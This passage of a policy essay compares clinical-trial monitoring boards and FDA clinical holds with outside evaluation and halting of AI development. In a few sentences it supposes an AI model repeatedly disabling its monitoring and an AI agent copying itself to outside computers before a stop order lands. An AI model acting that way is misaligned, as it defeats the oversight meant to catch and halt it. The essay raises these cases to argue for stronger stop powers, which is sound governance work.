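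Late in January 1989, the trial's data centre warned the institute that the gap had widened. The board held a conference call on 2 March, learned which group was which, and asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths. By the time it met on 16 and 17 April, the combined results for the three drugs had crossed the boundary, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. The institute learned of the recommendation the day it was made, and the investigators learned of it the next day.

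The slow part was therefore the board's own checking, which took 46 days from the conference call, while patients kept taking the drugs. But doctors trusted these drugs, and DeMets and Friedman point out that unconvincing evidence might not have changed their prescribing, which would have put even more people at risk. By the end of March 1989 the trial had assigned 1,727 of its planned 4,400 patients to a drug or a placebo, and the two drugs were stopped after only about 15 percent of the expected deaths had occurred.

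Moricizine, the third drug, was doing slightly better than placebo in April 1989, so the board recommended continuing with it alone in a redesigned trial. The new design also compared the drug with a placebo during the first two weeks, when doctors were checking whether it suppressed patients' extra heartbeats. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly in those two weeks, and the main comparison had less than a 10 percent chance of showing a benefit. The board recommended ending the trial. The original design could not have revealed this difference in early deaths, because every patient took an active drug during that period.

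This trial is a weak test of whether sponsors follow a recommendation to stop, because the institute had no drug to sell and its staff had seen the unblinded figures more than two weeks before the board did. It does show that a committee's authority is limited to its own trial. The board could advise on the patients in the trial, but many more people were taking the same drugs on ordinary prescriptions. To protect them, the institute and the investigators had to rely on warning regulators, doctors and the public. Similarly, a recommendation to one AI developer would not cover competitors using a similar model.

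### Torcetrapib

Pfizer had far more to lose in 2006. It had spent nearly $1 billion on torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, and was testing it in the ILLUMINATE trial. All 15,067 participants took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. On Thursday 30 November, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments in heart disease for decades.

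*End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that the monitors of a torcetrapib trial phoned on Friday evening to recommend stopping it. Pfizer's chief scientist heard at seven on Saturday morning, senior managers were discussing the news by eight, and before eleven they had decided to end the trial. The company began notifying hospitals that afternoon and announced just after nine in the evening that it had given up the drug. It also told doctors in its other torcetrapib trials to stop (Pfizer, 2006).

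The monitors had counted 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that a month earlier they had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop, and that nobody at the company had access to the comparison before 2 December. The difference was about four deaths per thousand patients, far too small for individual doctors to notice. One London centre had treated 148 participants, and none had died.

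Pfizer's announcement mentioned an imbalance in deaths and heart problems but no stopping boundary. If torcetrapib had no effect on deaths, the probability of a gap of at least 31 among 133 deaths would be about 0.007. This p-value is below Pocock's threshold for five looks (0.016) but above the Haybittle-Peto threshold (0.001). The monitors, however, were looking at the data every month. They were also considering heart failure and other problems, and had concluded that the results could not come to favour the drug.

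| | Arrhythmia trial, 1989 | Torcetrapib trial, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants compared | 1,455 | 15,067 |
| Deaths on the drug | 56 of 730 | 82 of 7,533 |
| Deaths in the comparison group | 22 of 725 | 51 of 7,534 |
| Boundary for harm | Advisory, one-sided 2.5 percent over the whole trial | None in the company's announcement |
| From recommendation to action | Investigators told the next day | Sponsor ended the trial within about 16 hours |

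PharmaTimes' *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (2007) reports that two cardiologists, Gorm Boje Jensen and John Hampton, defended the monitors against the charge of waiting too long. They thought it would be simplistic to say that the trial had caused 31 unnecessary deaths, because even this statistically significant difference could have been due to chance. They thought the monitors were right to let the trial continue until they could be reasonably confident of harm. They also recommended that boards receive data quickly and have at most five members, so that members can consult each other quickly.

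The monitors could act without first explaining the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) says the cause remained unknown. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, which seemed a likely cause, but patients with larger increases had lower death rates. An AI evaluator who finds that a model repeatedly disables its monitoring should likewise be able to recommend a stop before establishing why the model does so.

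Pfizer's speed is impressive, but the company had little reason to resist. A heart drug that increased deaths could not have won approval, so continuing the trial would have added costs and injured more people without saving the investment. Cases like this show that sponsors follow advice when the bad news also destroys the product's value. They are less informative about what a sponsor would do with a dangerous product that was still worth billions.

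### A sponsor that wanted to stop

Monitoring committees advise on whether it is safe and useful to continue a trial, but they cannot make a sponsor finish it. The CONVINCE trial began in 1996 to test whether Covera, a long-acting form of the blood-pressure drug verapamil, was as effective as two older drugs at preventing heart attacks, strokes and related deaths. It enrolled 16,602 people at 661 centres in 15 countries. The lead researcher, Henry Black, told the Associated Press that the sponsor ended the trial in 2000, two years early, citing "commercial reasons" without elaborating.

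HealthDay's *A Promising Blood Pressure Trial Cut Short* links the decision to a merger that April, when Pharmacia acquired the original sponsor, G.D. Searle. The company had already spent about $50 million. According to Black, neither the company nor the researchers knew the results at the time, so the decision wasn't an attempt to hide unfavorable results.

Wellbery's *COER Verapamil Is Ineffective in Preventing CV Disease* notes that fewer than a third of the planned events had occurred when the trial ended. Because it stopped so early, the trial could not establish that the drugs were equally good. Patients on Covera had 18 percent fewer heart attacks but 15 percent more strokes. They also had more hospital admissions for heart failure, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial* (2010). Black said the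 drug had been within a few events of proving better against heart attacks, but that is a generous reading given the worse result for strokes.

The medical journal JAMA published the unfinished study in 2003 with an editorial condemning the company. Bruce Psaty, a heart specialist who co-wrote the editorial, warned that stopping trials to save money would make it harder to recruit patients. Thousands of people had accepted the burdens of this trial so that doctors could learn which drug to use, and the sponsor ended it before it could provide most of the answer.

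An AI developer could likewise cancel an outside safety evaluation halfway through because a new model had made the old one commercially irrelevant, or because money was short. The power to halt the model would not help the evaluator, who would want more testing. The contract would have to guarantee access and funding until the evaluation was complete.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine figures

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure came from 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. The trial's monitoring board, appointed by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had seen later data. That night it wrote to the company and to government officials, objecting that AstraZeneca had used outdated figures that could mislead the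 public. Newspapers that obtained the letter reported that the vaccine was 69 to 74 percent effective in the later data.

The institute made the board's concern public within hours. AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from an interim analysis planned in advance, and on 25 March it published an updated result of 76 percent, based on 190 cases. The vaccine plainly worked and the correction was small, but the board objected to AstraZeneca's lack of candour in publishing the more flattering number when newer data were available.

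The board had no authority over the press release. Its objection concerned neither harm nor a reason to stop, so the usual reporting duties might never have made it public. The objection had an effect because the letter also went to a government institute that was willing to publish the concern. If AstraZeneca had been the only recipient, the public might have heard only the company's version. An AI evaluator could face the same problem if a developer quotes only the reassuring parts of the evaluator's report. A right to publish helps only if the evaluator can use it within days, while people are still paying attention to the original claim.

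### Why sponsors usually comply

A sponsor that receives a recommendation to stop a trial for harm has a written, dated warning from experts it chose. If the sponsor refuses to stop and patients die, their families' lawyers can use the warning to show that it knew of the danger, and its insurers and directors will understand this.

The sponsor also needs cooperation from people it doesn't control. It must report serious harm to the doctors running the trial, who can stop giving the drug to their own patients. Ethics boards can withdraw approval at their hospitals. The FDA's *On the Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2001), an early draft of its guidance, says these boards may act on a committee's recommendation to the sponsor. Participants would have to be told about the new risk, and many would leave. A sponsor that ignored all this would struggle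 to recruit hospitals for its next trial.

The FDA adds to these pressures, because it can impose a clinical hold once it learns of the danger and will later decide whether to approve the drug. Centocor had already learned the importance of the agency's trust in an earlier trial of HA-1A. One of its vice presidents attended a closed session and saw the interim results. The company then changed its plan for analysing the data and told the FDA that it hadn't seen any. When the agency found out, it went back to the original plan as far as it could, and the p-value for the drug's apparent effect on deaths rose from the published 0.012 to 0.6. The FDA asked for another trial, the one that ended a day after meeting its stopping rules.

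### Have sponsors refused?

A clear case of a company rejecting a recommendation to stop a trial for harm is hard to find. The nearest well-documented case is much milder. In July 2020, the committee monitoring a liver-cancer trial run by Celsion, a small company, recommended that Celsion consider stopping because the results had narrowly crossed the boundary for futility. The committee left the decision to Celsion, which kept following the patients until early 2021. All of them had already been enrolled and treated, so the delay exposed no one to new danger.

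Regulators sometimes see more risk in a trial than its monitoring committee does, and they can intervene despite the committee's advice. Crisp (2017) cites ATMOSPHERE, a heart-failure trial in which Germany's drug regulator asked the sponsor to discontinue one treatment even though the committee had been reassuring.

The shortage of known refusals is only moderate evidence that they are rare. No public register lists recommendations and sponsors' responses to them, the closed minutes stay private during the trial, and members have usually promised confidentiality. A company could also quietly persuade a committee to soften its advice, which would leave no refusal to find. But a refusal followed by many deaths would probably become public through the FDA, a lawsuit or the published results. The statistician Steven Goodman noted in I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009)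 that many people take part in stopping a trial. Their involvement makes a refusal harder to hide.

### When an outside evaluator warns an AI developer

Most of the pressures on a drug sponsor are weaker for an AI developer, or missing.

| Pressure to comply | Drug sponsor | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Serious, unexpected harm goes to the FDA and the trial's doctors | California requires reports of critical safety incidents, but a warning alone isn't an incident |
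| People who can refuse to take part | Doctors, ethics boards and patients | Staff and large customers, if they hear of the warning |
| Liability | A written warning helps injured patients prove their case | Similar in principle, but harm may be harder to trace to one model |
| Reputation | The sponsor needs hospitals and patients for its next trial | Depends largely on what the evaluator may publish |
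| Loss of the product's value | A drug that causes excess deaths is usually worthless | A dangerous model may still be very profitable |

The last row is the most important because torcetrapib's danger destroyed its commercial value, while in AI the danger and the value often come from the same ability. A model that can find flaws in other companies' software is useful to both security teams and criminals. Its developer may therefore still have billions of dollars of revenue to protect after an evaluator recommends a halt.

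Developers may face growing pressure as they sell shares to the public, because they must tell investors about important risks. Days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But METR had not recommended a halt, so the episode doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to such a recommendation.

### A written answer or a veto?

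One way to strengthen an evaluator's advice is to require the developer to accept or reject each recommendation in writing by a fixed deadline, give reasons, name the executive responsible, and send a copy to a public authority. US transport law has a similar rule for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order changes. The Secretary of Transportation must respond formally to the board's recommendations within 90 days. An AI deadline could be much shorter, given that Pfizer abandoned a billion-dollar drug in less than a day.

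Requiring developers to answer a stop recommendation in writing would recreate some of the pressures that work in medicine. A written refusal would be evidence in a later lawsuit, and a regulator would know about the dispute before any accident. The reply would also let the developer correct a mistaken recommendation. Outside assessors see only part of a developer's work, and may not know that engineers have already fixed a problem or that a hospital depends on the model. Evaluators who can only advise may speak up earlier, on weaker evidence, because a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken shutdown. DeMets, Pocock and Julian, in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, treat even statistical stopping rules as guidelines, since a committee has to use judgement when a trial is going badly, and a reply can improve that kind of judgement.

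The case for a binding veto is that a developer can honestly explain in writing why it refused to pause, and the refusal can still be bad for everyone else. Suppose a pause would cost the developer $600 million and remove a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The pause is worth $1 billion to society. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so the pause is worth only $500 million to them and they will refuse it. These figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever an accident could do more damage than the company could pay for.

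Timing also favours a veto. The arrhythmia board could spend 46 days checking its data because the deaths came a few at a time, and a later stop still protected the remaining patients. An AI agent copying itself to outside computers may finish before the developer has to answer a recommendation to stop, and publishing model weights is also irreversible.

Evaluators may hesitate to use a veto when a mistake would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a veto would give developers a stronger motive to influence who is chosen as evaluator. It is therefore best reserved for a short list of actions that could do irreversible harm before the developer could respond. For these, the evaluator's recommendation to stop would take effect at once and lapse after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless a public authority extended it. For slower problems, such as a gradual rise in misleading answers,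 requiring the developer to respond within days is probably enough, provided that someone other than the developer reads the response.

Even a veto needs someone to enforce it. If the veto exists only in a contract, a developer can break the contract and pay damages, or refuse to renew it. Stopping a company that has decided to go ahead requires an authority with the legal power to order a halt and punish disobedience.

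## Ordering a stop: how the FDA imposes a clinical hold

The FDA can stop a trial with a telephone call. A single official can make the decision, and the sponsor gets no hearing first. The rules are in section 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. As of June 2026, the FDA had last amended that section in 2009, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

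### The 30-day default

An IND goes into effect automatically after the 30-day wait, so to prevent a first trial, the FDA has to read the filing, find a fault and issue an order before the time runs out. An application to sell a drug, however, needs the FDA's explicit approval, so a backlog at the agency delays the company.

The FDA has to intervene to stop a trial, but it doesn't have to prove that the drug would hurt anyone. It can impose a hold because the filing lacks the information needed to assess the risks. A sponsor that has skipped a required animal study can't object that nobody has shown the drug to be toxic, because the sponsor has to supply the evidence.

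The 30-day wait applies to the IND, not to each trial. Once an IND is in effect, the sponsor can start another trial as soon as it has sent the FDA the new protocol and an ethics board has approved it. If the FDA objects to the new trial, its main way to stop it is a hold, and the trial may already have begun.

A body with the power to halt AI development would benefit from the same division of labour. It could almost never prove that a model will cause a catastrophe, but it could easily establish that a developer had not submitted a required test result or security plan. The law would therefore have to require developers to file before a training run or release, and specify what the filing must contain. If developers don't have to file anything, an agency may fail to object to a project only because it hasn't heard about it.

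### Grounds for a hold

The grounds depend on the type of trial. The table leaves out the special rules for treatment outside trials and for research without consent.

| Type of trial | The FDA may impose a hold if |
|---|---|
| Any phase | Participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury |
| | The doctors running the trial are not qualified to do so |
| | The investigator brochure, which tells those doctors what is known about the drug, is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete |
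| | The IND contains too little information to assess the risks |
| | A trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring |
| Phase 2 or 3 | The plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives" |
| Trials not designed to be adequate and well controlled | Any ground above applies, or another listed reason does, such as the trial drawing patients away from a better-designed study |

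When the FDA codified these grounds in 1987, some commenters objected to the one about scientific design. One wanted it to cover Phase 1 as well, arguing that nobody can judge a study's safety without examining its scientific merit. Several others wanted to remove it because they thought the FDA should not stop a study for weak science. Another said that the agency should not interrupt an expensive investigation without a well-founded concern for the participants' safety.

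The FDA kept deficient design as a ground for holding Phase 2 and 3 trials. It reasoned that a study that cannot meet its objectives exposes people to risk for no benefit and wastes years the sponsor could have spent on a better one. ItChose the standard "clearly deficient" to put a substantial burden on itself, so that reviewers would not stop trials over trivial or easily corrected flaws. It accepted that some poorly designed Phase 1 studies would go ahead, but it expected few of them and would still review each one for safety.

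The FDA therefore needs a strong scientific case to stop a Phase 3 trial over its design, but to stop a trial with an incomplete filing, it only has to identify what is missing. The general ground of unreasonable risk also covers problems that the list doesn't mention. For example, poor manufacturing is a listed ground for terminating an IND but not for imposing a hold. The FDA explained that it could still impose a hold if the defect put participants at unreasonable and significant risk.

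The FDA can also impose a hold because an investigator brochure is misleading or erroneous, even if nobody has been hurt. One commenter asked the agency to act only on brochures that were "materially" misleading. The FDA refused because it presumes that any misleading or erroneous statement in a brochure is material. AI developers publish similar documents about their models' abilities and test results, which outside evaluators and customers use to decide what precautions to take. An AI rule could likewise allow regulators to halt development when one of these documents is misleading.

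### From a concern to an order

Before issuing a hold, the FDA must try to discuss the problem with the sponsor and resolve it, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. Commenters in 1987 complained that this discussion could mean anything from a casual phone call to a formal meeting. The FDA declined to specify its form, saying it would depend on how imminent the danger was and whether the right people were available on both sides.

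The order comes from the director of the FDA division that reviews the drug, or from someone acting on the director's behalf. It may be oral or written, and it must identify the studies it covers and briefly explain the reason for the hold. A fuller written explanation must follow as soon as possible, and within 30 days. The FDA had proposed a 15-day limit but decided that might not be enough time to write a complete explanation.

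A sponsor can spend a month under a hold with only a brief account of the reasons. In November 2019, the gene-therapy company Regenxbio sued the FDA over holds on its treatment for two eye diseases, claiming that the agency had given no advance warning or reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, according to *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) in Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation. University researchers usually lack the money and lawyers to put this kind of pressure on the agency.

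Ending an IND permanently takes much longer. The FDA must normally send the sponsor a written proposal, allow 30 days for a reply, and offer a hearing if it rejects the reply. It can skip these steps if continuing the trial presents "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals", but only the head of the FDA's drugs centre or biologics centre can make that decision, and the FDA must still offer the sponsor a hearing afterwards.

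The FDA requires more procedure for more permanent actions. The official who knows the file can stop a trial quickly because the stop is temporary, but someone more senior has to decide whether to end it permanently. If only the political head of an AI agency could order a pause, the agency would act more slowly and each decision would be exposed to more lobbying.

### Full holds, partial holds and people already on the drug

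A hold on every trial under an IND is a full hold, and a narrower one is a partial hold. In 1987 one commenter objected that it would be unreasonable to halt a study with six investigators because one was unqualified. The FDA agreed that the hold would ordinarily cover only that investigator's part of the study.

The FDA can let current participants keep taking the drug during a hold, for example if a cancer patient's tumour is shrinking and stopping would be more dangerous than the side effects. When the FDA imposes a hold to protect enrolment in a better trial, or because a competing drug looks better, it usually intends only to stop new patients from joining.

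The LINNET trial is an example of a partial hold on an ongoing study. MacroGenics was testing lorigerlimab, an experimental drug, in people with gynaecological cancers. Four patients had serious safety events, and one death was related to the treatment. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* reports that the company paused enrolment itself and told the FDA, which then imposed the hold. Current participants could stay on the drug. The hold changed little for patients immediately, but MacroGenics could no longer restart enrolment whenever it chose.

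A clinical hold can't take participants off a treatment they have already received in a single dose. Most gene therapies use a virus to carry new genetic material into the body's cells, and doctors can't remove it afterward. A hold on such a trial protects only the people who haven't yet been treated. AI model weights pose the same difficulty because developers can't recall them once they are published.

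### How often the FDA imposes holds, and why

The best figures on new applications are from fiscal year 2013, when the FDA's drugs centre received 1,410 first-time INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the 30 days. The other 91 percent could go ahead, nearly the same share as the FDA had reported thirty years earlier. The hold rate was similar for rare and common diseases, and for companies and academic researchers.

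Problems with the drug's chemistry or manufacturing were the most common reason for holds, followed by problems with the plan for treating patients and then with the animal tests. Sponsors could have avoided many of these holds by following guidelines the FDA had already published.

The 8.9 percent understates the FDA's influence. If a reviewer phones on day 20 and the sponsor lowers the starting dose, the trial begins on time and no hold appears in the figures. Other sponsors may withdraw their filings when they learn that a hold is coming.

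Of 956 cancer drugs whose sponsors filed INDs between 2014 and 2017, the FDA put 75, or about 8 percent, on hold. Two-thirds of those holds, about 50, came before a Phase 1 study began, usually because the FDA had questions about safety, the first dose or the plan for raising it.

More recent counts cover more holds but don't separate new trials from running ones. Pink Sheet obtained these:

| FDA centre | Year | Holds | Details |
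|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Fiscal 2012 | 198 | The lowest in 12 years |
| Drugs | Fiscal 2018 | 234 | |
| Drugs | Fiscal 2022 | 380 | 259 full and 121 partial, the highest in 12 years |
| Biologics | 2022 | 115 | 70 for cell and gene therapies, down from 147 in 2018 |

A rough calculation suggests that many of the drugs centre's holds fall on studies added later or already running. The centre received 1,960 new INDs in 2025, 1,210 from commercial sponsors and 750 from researchers, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. Putting 8.9 percent of them on hold would mean about 174 holds, fewer than half of the 380 in 2022. But this calculation combines figures from three different years, and the rate for new applications may have risen since 2013. The cancer figures also suggest the opposite, so the true split is uncertain.

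The totals vary by source. The two centres' figures for 2022 add up to 495 holds, while a count based on records that the FDA released under the Freedom of Information Act gives 747. By that count, holds averaged 557 a year from 2011 to 2016 and 664 a year from 2017 to 2021. The totals may differ because the counts treat repeated holds on one IND differently or include different applications.

The total number of holds grew in both counts, but so did the number of trials. Between 2014 and 2021, holds rose by 66 percent and applications by 43 percent, so the number of holds per application rose by only about 16 percent.

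### Sarepta in 2025

In July 2025 the FDA issued Sarepta Therapeutics an order and a request on the same day, and the company responded to them very differently. Sarepta sold Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles. The FDA had put an early trial of Elevidys on hold in June 2018 and lifted the hold two months later. In June 2023 it granted the therapy accelerated approval, which is based on early signs of benefit, and it widened the approved use a year later.

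Two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta announced the deaths in March and June 2025. After the second death, the company stopped shipping the product for patients who couldn't walk but continued to supply it for those who could.

A third patient, a 51-year-old man, had also died of liver failure in June. He was in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, which used the same type of virus as Elevidys. The public learned of his death from news reports in mid-July. A day or two earlier, Sarepta had announced job cuts and a new safety warning for Elevidys without mentioning his death.

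On Friday 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on clinical hold and asked the company to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused that day, arguing that its data showed no new safety problem in patients who could still walk. The FDA publicly announced both the request and the refusal.

| | Limb-girdle trials | Elevidys |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Experimental | Approved for sale |
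| FDA's action on 18 July | Clinical hold | Request to stop shipping |
| Could Sarepta refuse? | No | Yes, and it did |
| What followed | The trials could not proceed without the FDA's agreement | Sarepta agreed on 21 July to pause, and did so at the end of the next day |

Sarepta changed its mind over the weekend. It said it wanted to keep a productive relationship with the FDA, which still had to approve the new safety warning and would judge the company's future products. The FDA's request took about four days to work, and it worked because of the agency's bargaining power and the publicity. The treatment cannot be reversed, so a child infused during those days would have kept whatever risk it carried.

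After a short pause, the FDA told Sarepta on 28 July that it could resume shipments for patients who could walk. The agency had investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil and concluded that Elevidys had not caused it. In November it approved a label that limited the therapy to patients aged four or over who can walk and carried the FDA's most prominent type of warning, about liver failure.

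This outcome partly supports both sides. Sarepta was right that the FDA would end up distinguishing patients who could walk from those who couldn't, and a total ban on shipments would have denied the first group a treatment that the agency still considered worth selling. But the company couldn't have known this on 18 July, when three patients had died and the FDA hadn't finished its investigation. The hold may have had little effect on Sarepta, since the company had just announced that it was setting aside most of its limb-girdle programme.

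The FDA's regulations make the same distinction between orders and requests. The agency's advice to a sponsor about an IND is "solely advisory" unless a hold order accompanies it. A sponsor that ignores an order risks having its IND terminated, and without an IND it generally can't ship an unapproved drug for testing.

Clinical holds cover only investigations. The FDA has other powers over approved biological products, such as suspending their licences, but it chose to ask the company first. The agency was thus at its strongest before the product had customers, when a stop would have upset the fewest people. An AI body whose binding powers ended when a model was released would be in a similar position. It could order a stop while only the developer knew about the model, but would have to persuade the company once millions of people were using it.

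### Who learns of a hold

The FDA sends its hold letter to the sponsor and generally doesn't publish it. Its disclosure rules normally bar it from even revealing that an IND exists unless that is already public. Pink Sheet notes that information about holds comes from sponsors, so the FDA's own announcement about Sarepta was unusual.

Sponsors must tell the doctors in a trial about significant new risks, and participants are likely to learn of a hold if it means they have to stop taking the drug. Listed companies tell investors about a hold when they consider it important enough to announce, but universities and private companies have no stock-market shareholders to inform. Academic and other research sponsors filed 38 percent of the new INDs that the drugs centre received in 2025, so many holds may never become public.

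A company that announces a hold also chooses how to describe it. FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites a 2015 internal analysis of a different type of decision, the agency's refusals to approve drugs for sale. The analysis found that companies announcing a refusal left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. Nobody has published a similar figure for holds, but companies have the same reason to be selective.

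In 2025, the FDA began publishing its rejection letters, called complete response letters, starting with more than 200 from 2020 to 2024. These letters are unrelated to the complete response that a sponsor sends to get a hold lifted. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) reports that the agency stopped releasing new letters in April 2026, after an unnamed sponsor complained that companies had too little say and that published letters had revealed confidential commercial details.

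In October the FDA was still presenting the publication of complete response letters as its standing practice (Studna, 2026, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*). A month later it appeared to have paused the releases (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Even if they resume, they concern drugs that a company has applied to sell, and most drugs under a clinical hold are years from such an application.

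Two other changes may affect holds more directly. The FDA now encourages sponsors to disclose that they have filed an IND, though Studna reports that companies or third parties already disclose about 96 percent of filings for novel drugs. In August 2026 the agency agreed to share nonpublic information with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors. If a company describes a serious hold as a minor delay, the commission may now be able to check that description against the FDA's account. Studna mentions no plan to publish hold letters.

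Secrecy has some justification in drug development, because a hold letter may describe a manufacturing process that competitors could copy, and an early suspicion about a drug may turn out to be wrong. But other companies testing similar drugs may need the warning. If one sponsor's trial stops because a type of virus damages the liver, a competitor using that virus should know before it treats its next patient. FDA reviewers see both companies' files and can act on what they learn, but the competitor's scientists can't see the other sponsor's file.

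The case for publishing is stronger in AI, where most of the people at risk don't work for the developer and have no doctor or ethics board to warn them. The FDA's 85 percent figure is also a reason not to let the developer write the only public account. An agency could announce a stop on the day it orders one, give its scope and general reason, and withhold technical details that would help a competitor or an attacker.

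### Do holds delay useful drugs?

Critics accuse the FDA of stopping trials over problems that a conversation could have solved. In March 2023 two members of Congress, Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo, made this complaint about cell and gene therapies to Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's biologics centre. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, told Pink Sheet the agency might start asking questions on the 29th day. He said some trials never came off hold after three to five rounds of questions, and that sponsors had to supply something close to a small marketing application just to run more tests.

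Scheineson also said that the FDA used to leave questions about effectiveness until Phase 3 and let early trials proceed if animal tests showed the drug was safe. If reviewers now stop Phase 1 trials because they doubt the drug works, they are bringing back the scientific second-guessing the 1987 rule was meant to keep out of that phase. He gave no figures on how often this happens, and lawyers in his field mostly hear from companies with complaints.

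Marks attributed the number of holds to more companies running trials, many of them with little experience, and to some filings lacking essential information. The 2013 figures support his point about filings, since the most common reason for holds was manufacturing problems that sponsors could have avoided. Holds on cell and gene therapies had also fallen by half since 2018, so the complaint from Congress came after the worst years. But Marks accepted that his centre's workload contributed and said it would look for more agreeable ways to settle some of the issues.

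The 30-day default has a weakness when reviewers are overworked. A reviewer who hasn't finished by the deadline can only let the trial start or impose a hold, because the rule doesn't allow an extension. Sceptics suspect that the agency uses late questions and holds to get more time. The fixed deadline was supposed to protect sponsors from a slow regulator, but an overworked regulator can respond by stopping more trials. An AI agency with a short deadline and too few technical staff would be tempted to do the same. One remedy is to allow a single short extension, with a published reason, that doesn't count as a finding against the developer.

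By 2026 the FDA's own leaders were making some of the critics' arguments. Karim Mikhail, then acting head of the biologics centre, wrote in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors afraid of a hold routinely submit too much data. He blamed guidance that doesn't specify what a Phase 1 trial needs, and warned that trials that take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China.

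Counts of holds don't include this delay. If fear of a hold leads a hundred sponsors to spend three extra months on animal tests, and the FDA then lets all of them proceed, their trials still count as having started on time. But holds can't explain most of the gap with China. The FDA places fewer than one in ten new applications on hold, and Mikhail also lists slow ethics reviews, hospital contracts and enrolment among the causes of delay.

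In September the agency opened a pilot programme in which research institutions help companies prepare their INDs, and FDA staff review each part as soon as it is ready. The FDA (2026) hopes that finding problems earlier will reduce the risk of a hold on the first trial in people. The agency keeps its 30-day review and its power to impose a hold.

A mistaken hold can do great harm. Suppose a drug has a one-in-ten chance of reaching patients and would then save 1,000 lives a year. A hold that delays it by three months would cause 25 expected deaths, about as many people as a small Phase 1 trial enrols. Those patients will never know that a hold affected them, whereas a participant killed by an experimental drug can be identified. Officials therefore have more to fear from letting a bad trial start than from delaying a good one.

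These figures are invented, and they favor the critics, since few drugs save that many lives. A hold often just brings forward a delay that would have come anyway. If the tablets contain a dangerous impurity, the sponsor will have to fix it eventually, and it is better to do so before anyone falls ill. One bad trial can also set back a whole field, as happened to gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial in 1999.

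Better guidance would reduce over-preparation by sponsors without weakening the FDA's power to stop a trial. The FDA can order a hold for insufficient information without proving harm, which makes this ground easy to use but also easy to abuse. Sponsors can predict what will satisfy the agency only if it has told them beforehand what a filing must contain. AI developers would need at least as much detail, because they would not have decades of earlier filings to copy.

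## Lifting a hold: what must be shown before work resumes

A clinical hold does not expire. Under the regulation published in the eCFR, a sponsor may resume a trial only after the FDA notifies it that the trial may proceed, even if the agency misses its deadline for answering. By contrast, a new IND takes effect if the FDA does nothing for 30 days.

### From the hold letter to an answer

The FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for staff of its drugs centre, requires a hold letter to give the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor must take to resume the trial. Reviewers often have other comments on the trial, which they must label as "nonhold" issues so the sponsor knows which demands it has to meet before restarting and which are only advice. The sponsor answers the nonhold issues separately.

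The sponsor then prepares its complete response, which has no deadline but must address every deficiency in the letter. FDA guidance asks the sponsor to type "CLINICAL HOLD COMPLETE RESPONSE" in large bold letters at the top of the cover letter, so that staff recognize the document and start the review period. The agency then has 30 calendar days to reply in writing, with reasons. It can lift the hold, continue it, or replace a full hold with a partial one.

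A sponsor's response can be complete without being good enough to lift the hold. Suppose the hold letter asks for a three-month study in monkeys, and the sponsor argues that its existing study in rats is sufficient. The drugs centre would count that deficiency as addressed, though not necessarily resolved. It must reply within 30 days, but it may keep the hold in place.

The biologics centre, which handles gene therapies and vaccines, uses a looser definition of a complete response. Under the FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023), a response is complete if the centre finds it adequate for making a decision. This gives its reviewers more discretion to decide that the review period hasn't started. They also have up to 30 days to tell a sponsor that its response is incomplete, compared with 14 days at the drugs centre.

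Suppose a gene-therapy company responds to a clinical hold on 1 March. On 31 March the FDA's biologics centre replies that an analysis is missing. The company supplies it on 20 April, and the FDA lifts the hold on 20 May. That is 80 days after the company's first response, even though the agency met every deadline.

Sending more data during the review can also delay the decision, because the FDA may either consider them in the days remaining or start a new 30-day clock. Reviewers may also continue the hold because of new deficiencies in the response itself. That is reasonable when a redesigned trial creates a new danger, but it means the original letter may not list everything the sponsor has to fix.

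| Step | Time limit | If nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
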